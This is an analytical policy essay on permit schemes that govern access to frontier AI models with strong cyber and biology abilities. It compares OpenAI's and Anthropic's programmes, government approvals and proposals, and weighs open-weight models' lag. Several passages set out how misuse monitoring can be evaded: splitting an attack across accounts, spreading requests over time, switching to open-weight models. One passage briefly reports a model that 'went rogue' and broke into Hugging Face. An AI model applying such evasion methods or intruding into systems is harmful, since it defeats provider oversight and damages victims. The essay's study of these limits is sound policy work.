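A provider can see that a reseller's account is busy without knowing how many people are using it or who they are. OpenAI bans reselling Daybreak access, which gives it a clear reason to withdraw the permit of any company that does so. Honest companies can follow the ban, but proxy networks will ignore it, so the provider still has to look for shared payment methods and coordinated requests. It can do some of this without reading prompts, since account and billing records aren't customer content.

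Storing data with customers may make coordinated misuse harder to find. Anthropic says the most sophisticated misuse can stretch across several accounts. If its software examines each customer's storage separately, a group could divide an attack among three organisations and leave a harmless-looking part in each. To catch this, the software would need to compare data across customers without revealing one company's work to another, and Anthropic doesn't explain how in its announcement.

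An attacker can also spread requests over time. If someone asks about a flaw in January and remote access in March, the two conversations may not fall within the same 30-day window. A provider could keep a record of past alerts for longer than the text, but that helps only if the January conversation triggered an alert. The attacker could also give the first answer to an open-weight model and do the rest in private.

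In such cases the first useful warning may come from a victim who finds an exploit on a server and asks where it came from. If the conversation that produced the exploit was not flagged at the time, investigators would normally have about a month to request it under Anthropic's standard rule.

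## How the schemes compare, and the limits they share

Monitoring covers only the people a scheme admits, and the schemes admit very different people. In the schemes that have operated so far, a company that sells AI models, the US government or both decide whom to admit. The proposals would share that decision with universities, licensing bodies and public regulators.

| Scheme | Who decides | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What is monitored | How it ends | Appeal |
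|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | OpenAI | Individuals (Blue), organisations (Blue and Red) | Fewer refusals and, in Red, special cyber models | Requests, though some customers keep the content | OpenAI withdraws it, or the holder drops a required security setting | Mostly reapplication |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Individuals (lowest tier), security teams, testing firms | Mythos and other models with fewer blocks | Stored prompts and answers, with some exemptions | Anthropic narrows or withdraws it after a violation | Reapplication after seven days |
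| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Research organisations, US university labs | Biology models | Use of the models, more strictly in the lower tier | The organisation removes a user, or OpenAI ends access | Not described |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The company under evaluation | Evaluators it selects | Internal systems and unreleased models | Access to staff and data, and what the evaluators publish | The agreed project ends | Transluce can go to a board committee |
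| US government approval, June to July 2026 | White House and Commerce Department | Selected companies, mostly American | Early or restored access | Nothing made public | General release, or a new order | No public procedure |
| AI driver's licence (proposal) | Independent issuers | Anyone with identification who passes a course | Ordinary use of advanced models | Whether users have a licence | No expiry date | Not described |
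| Differential access (proposal) | Providers, with government help | Organisations that can protect others | Anything from discounts to restricted models | More logging for riskier functions | Lower-priority groups lose access as risk rises | Not described |
| Vouching for scientists (proposal) | A research institution and the provider | Scientists with a recognised institution or sponsor | Biological design tools | Designs and patterns of use | Suspension after human review | Left to whoever runs it |
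| Toh and Jain's tiers (proposal) | Public evaluators classify models, providers admit users | Organisations with a legitimate need | The most powerful systems | Logged activity | The provider cuts off the user | Not described |

Transluce, an evaluator, can take a dispute with OpenAI to someone outside the company's management. No security firm or laboratory that depends on a permit appears to have an equivalent right.

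### A two-person firm applies

Suppose Ana and Bruno run a penetration-testing firm in Montevideo, Uruguay, which they registered two years ago. Their clients are a hospital and a few small banks. Ana and Bruno are both skilled, but only Ana has a certificate in offensive security, and the firm has never been publicly credited with finding a flaw. They want a model that will write exploits so they can show the hospital which of its weaknesses are real. Assume both providers offer their programmes in Uruguay.

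At OpenAI, Ana could apply for Blue on her own, but exploit development falls under Red. To get Red, the firm would have to apply as an organisation and set up single sign-on for its two employees.

Even a Red permit might not cover the hospital, because OpenAI restricts ordinary permits to internal use and the hospital is a customer. The founders could easily miss this and think the hospital's consent was enough. They would probably need to join the partner programme, where a new firm can only register its interest. They would also have to check who their clients are, because OpenAI treats assistance to sanctioned entities as cyber abuse.

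Anthropic would probably give Ana and Bruno Defense Access within days. Red Team Access is harder to get, because a small firm without an accreditation or a public credit needs at least two certified testers, and theirs has only two people. Bruno would have to pass an exam, and if either of them left, the firm would no longer meet the standard. They must also attest that they carry out background checks, which they would have to do on each other.

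The firm could shorten the process with one recent CVE credit in its name, which would replace the small-firm documents. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so with Defense Access the founders could use Mythos to look for a flaw in an open-source program, report it and apply again with the credit. This is a good route for newcomers because they help the public while building a record. With Red Team Access, they could then apply to test the hospital as a managed service.

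The US government would have blocked these developers in June 2026 because of their nationality, regardless of their occupation. Its later list of trusted partners has no public application form. Another export order could also cancel any permits OpenAI and Anthropic had given them.

The driver's licence would be the easiest permit to get, but it would only make it legal for a developer to use an advanced model. It wouldn't oblige a provider to relax its safeguards, so the model could still refuse to write an exploit for a licensed developer.

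### Choices for a public scheme

A government that wanted to do better would first have to choose who issues the permits. A provider may profit from one applicant and compete with another. Officials can check criminal records and are accountable to voters, but they can also hide their criteria, as they did in Washington. An independent issuer has no model to sell, but it has a reason to approve applicants if they pay its fees.

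The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* suggests that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept, while an industry body under government oversight does the technical work of evaluating models, as in finance and electric power. A similar arrangement would suit permits. The body could verify applicants and collect a levy from providers instead of charging applicants. Providers would still monitor use, because they can cut off an attacker immediately. Most of the body's board should come from outside the AI companies, or the body would have the same conflict of interest as a provider.

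The government must also decide whether to license people or organisations. An organisation can control devices and answer for its staff, while a certificate and a record of good conduct belong to a person. A permit could record both the person and the organisation. If Bruno left the firm, he would lose access to its clients' systems that day but keep his verified identity and qualifications for his next job. An independent bug hunter could hold only the personal part of the permit and use it for lower-risk work.

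One permit for all providers would save Ana and Bruno from proving the same facts twice. But a mistaken refusal would shut them out everywhere, and a thief with a stolen permit could use every model. A shared record of facts is a better compromise. The issuer would confirm the firm's registration, staff and certificates once, and each provider would decide what to unlock, because providers' models and safeguards differ.

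With fixed criteria, like Anthropic's, Bruno knows what to work towards. But a fixed list can exclude someone with ten years of good work and no exam result, and a criminal can study for the exam and pass. A public scheme could guarantee its lower tiers to anyone who meets the published criteria, accept equivalent evidence, and reserve discretion for the most dangerous tiers. Applicants refused at those tiers should get written reasons and an appeal to someone other than the person who refused them.

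Permits should also expire, because both the holder and the model change. A firm may lose its only qualified tester, or a provider may release a much stronger model under the same programme. The issuer could recheck the basic facts every year, mostly automatically, and require a new review when a model crosses a set level of capability. OpenAI already does something similar by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The restriction should also end once anyone can download an equally capable model, because the permit is then mostly paperwork.

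Losing a permit without warning can leave a tester unable to finish a job. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing a Blue permit without explanation the day after receiving the welcome email. The operator of a public scheme could suspend access immediately when it suspects an attack, but give notice before ending a permit over a missing document.

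A permit scheme should also be able to issue temporary permits to organisations under attack. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after OpenAI's models broke into the company, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark* (2026). The permit would have been more useful earlier, while Hugging Face's staff were working through the logs.

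### How far behind the open models are

Ana and Bruno could also avoid permits by using an open-weight model. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain that their security company, Hacktron, is considering this because a government might restrict a closed model, or its provider might add hidden safeguards that make it worse at security work. Hacktron gave eight models the same tools and asked them to rediscover 15 flaws that the maintainers of a web application had already fixed. The open models trailed the best closed ones by a narrow margin. The test covered one small application, and Hacktron sells AI-driven testing.

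Broader tests put the delay in cybersecurity at roughly four to seven months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model the institute had tested, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

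The research group Epoch AI found a similar delay in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. By October, the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

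The gap looks smaller in tests of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared them only with publicly available closed models, so the gap to restricted or unreleased models may be larger.

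A delay in months also doesn't show how much the closed models improved in that time. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on models' attempts to break into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale in July, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, which arrived in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An open model a few months behind could therefore be much less capable than the latest closed models.

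The test attack was easier than a real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still good evidence of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete exploit. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models have improved at hacking since early 2025 but consistently stayed behind American ones.

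The company Vals found a smaller difference in two simulated break-ins, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. GPT-6 Sol with a Daybreak permit achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and DeepSeek, an open model, achieved 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the models had to move from one company's network into another's, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol is not OpenAI's strongest model for this work, so these results probably understate the capabilities that the most selective permits give access to.

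The evidence for biology is much thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, which suggests that a refused applicant could get some help elsewhere. However, the tests compared it with general models, so they don't show how far it trails a specialised one such as GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Success at computer tasks also doesn't prove that a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

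Ana and Bruno would struggle to run the best open models themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which advocates open models. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server trails the leader by 10 points on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip trails by 23.

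They could rent access from a hosting company instead, but its systems would process the hospital's secrets. Hosting companies could also vet their customers. However, a criminal can look for one that doesn't, and a well-funded gang could buy its own machines.

### Does a short lead help defenders?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that arguments about restricting Mythos no longer matter much because open models have progressed. That would follow if a few months' head start were useless, but the best evidence so far suggests that it helped the first companies in Project Glasswing.

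*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the number of flaws disclosed in the products of 13 large firms with early access to Mythos Preview and 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Disclosures for the firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm each month. The firms with access took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

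The size of the benefit is uncertain because Anthropic chose which firms got access and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. Mediafax reports that the gain was only about 40 per cent when the Glasswing members were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. These firms are more similar to the members, so 40 per cent may be the better guide to what Mythos added to tools that anyone could buy. That figure could be too low, because Anthropic gave more than 40 unnamed organisations access at the launch and some of them may be in the comparison group.

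Attackers don't appear to have taken advantage of the extra disclosures. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number exploited didn't change. If a firm discloses 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers exploit two in either case, the share halves although nobody is safer. Mosk's results are therefore good evidence that the disclosures did no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. The disclosures might have prevented some if attacks would otherwise have increased as criminals got better tools.

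A software fix protects users only after they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the time between when a fix is published in Firefox's source code and when it reaches users' computers. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks against six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Restricted models can make this worse, because every flaw that Mythos finds may lead to another published fix for attackers to study. Companies can reduce the danger by releasing the update sooner or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready.

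Finding flaws faster also doesn't make the rest of the work faster. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the costs with a simple model. In simplified notation, the cost of each accepted fix is

(G + V + R + T) / (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, V of checking them, R of preparing repairs and T of reviewing and releasing those repairs. N is the number of reports and s is the share that describe genuine flaws.

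In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 reports for $20,000, and 200 of them are genuine. Checking all the reports costs $200,000, and repairing and releasing the genuine ones costs another $200,000, so each fix costs $2,100. If the model were free, each fix would still cost $2,000. A volunteer project may therefore benefit less from a free permit than from a paid engineer. A better model could help more by raising the share of genuine reports or by writing a patch that the maintainers can use.

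The time it takes to issue permits also shortens the lead. In October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to ordinary applicants, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 just below the original Mythos Preview. New permit holders were still ahead because Anthropic had since released stronger versions, but they had missed most of the head start that the first version gave Apple and Microsoft.

A six-month lead is therefore most useful to a company that can find and fix a flaw and update its customers automatically within weeks, and much less useful to a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system.

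### Kingmakers

In June, Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and suggested watching whether companies with access would do security work that others couldn't match. Mosk's results suggest that the Glasswing firms did, at least for a while. According to Mediafax, the number of finds credited to their own security teams rose from about four a month to 32.

Independent bug hunters who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. This is better than losing the work altogether, and it may make the other companies safer. But Mosk counted credits rather than income, and Apple or Google may pay more for a flaw than the companies the researchers moved to.

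*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in Anthropic. All four were among the eleven outside partners at Glasswing's launch. Any sensible list of keystone defenders would include them, since much of the world depends on their cloud services, operating systems, browsers and chips. But Anthropic had published no criteria that a rejected competitor could use to check whether investment had influenced the selection.

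The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restricted access gives a few companies and officials too much control, and diverts money and attention from better defences. The second objection is less convincing. The paper cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the budget of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, but permits did not require that cut. A provider can also run a permit scheme and fund other defences, as Anthropic did in August when it announced wider access to Mythos and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

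The worry about control is more serious, because a company can favour some users without telling anyone. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, its safeguards silently passed certain requests to a weaker model if they detected a possible attempt to copy Fable's abilities. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A permit holder who gets worse answers may not know whether the task is too hard for the model or the provider has changed the terms of access without saying so.

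The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. The Economist goes further and calls staggered release to trusted institutions a good start. But it warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and a sudden release would then cause chaos.

These arguments support staged access only if each stage leads to a wider one. Anthropic widened access in stages, while OpenAI narrowed it for individuals by closing Red to them. Permits are easiest to defend when a provider announces the next stage in advance and must explain any delay. A fixed date with no option to delay would be too rigid, because testers might find a dangerous new ability the week before.

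### A duty of equal treatment

Ramzanali and Rajan would limit providers' power with a duty resembling net neutrality, which stops internet companies from favouring some traffic. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between "similarly situated" customers in access, price, speed or quality. It would have to treat outside companies as fairly as its own products and the firms it invests in. It would also have to publish its policies on refusing customers, but could still sell different tiers of service.

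Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied on Anthropic's models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic gave the start-up less than five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Under the proposed law, it could not have cut off Windsurf for that reason.

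The case for such a duty is stronger when customers have few alternatives. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 per cent of business spending on model APIs in 2025. They also describe a "serial monopoly", in which companies take turns in the lead and each can exploit its customers while it is ahead. A security firm that goes a few months without the leading model could lose clients to a competitor that has it.

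The proposal was published in January 2026, before the permit programmes for hacking tools existed, and would be difficult to apply to them. The outcome would depend almost entirely on which customers count as similarly situated. Ana and Bruno differ from Accenture in size, country and security staff, but they may do the same kind of test with the same client consent. If the law compared customers by the risk they pose, a certified two-person firm with secure devices could demand the same tier as Accenture, but the duty would do little for small firms if a provider could count size as a measure of risk.

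The draft law's exceptions are also broad. A provider does not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or those on certain government security lists, and it may act to prevent malicious or illegal activity. These exceptions are necessary, because providers should not have to sell a model that can write exploits to a ransomware gang. But a provider could also exclude a competitor by calling it a security risk, and the competitor would have trouble proving otherwise.

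The duty would not restrain the government either. The draft exempts a provider that complies in good faith with a law or regulation, so the duty would not have helped foreign customers when the export order was issued in June.

A narrower duty would be more practical for permits. Applicants who submit equivalent evidence for the same work should get the same tier within the same time, whether or not the provider invests in or competes with them. A provider that treats them differently would have to explain the added risk to an outside reviewer with access to confidential evidence. The provider would also publish approvals, refusals and waiting times by country and size of firm. If small foreign firms waited months while the provider's investors waited days, the reviewer could examine those cases first.
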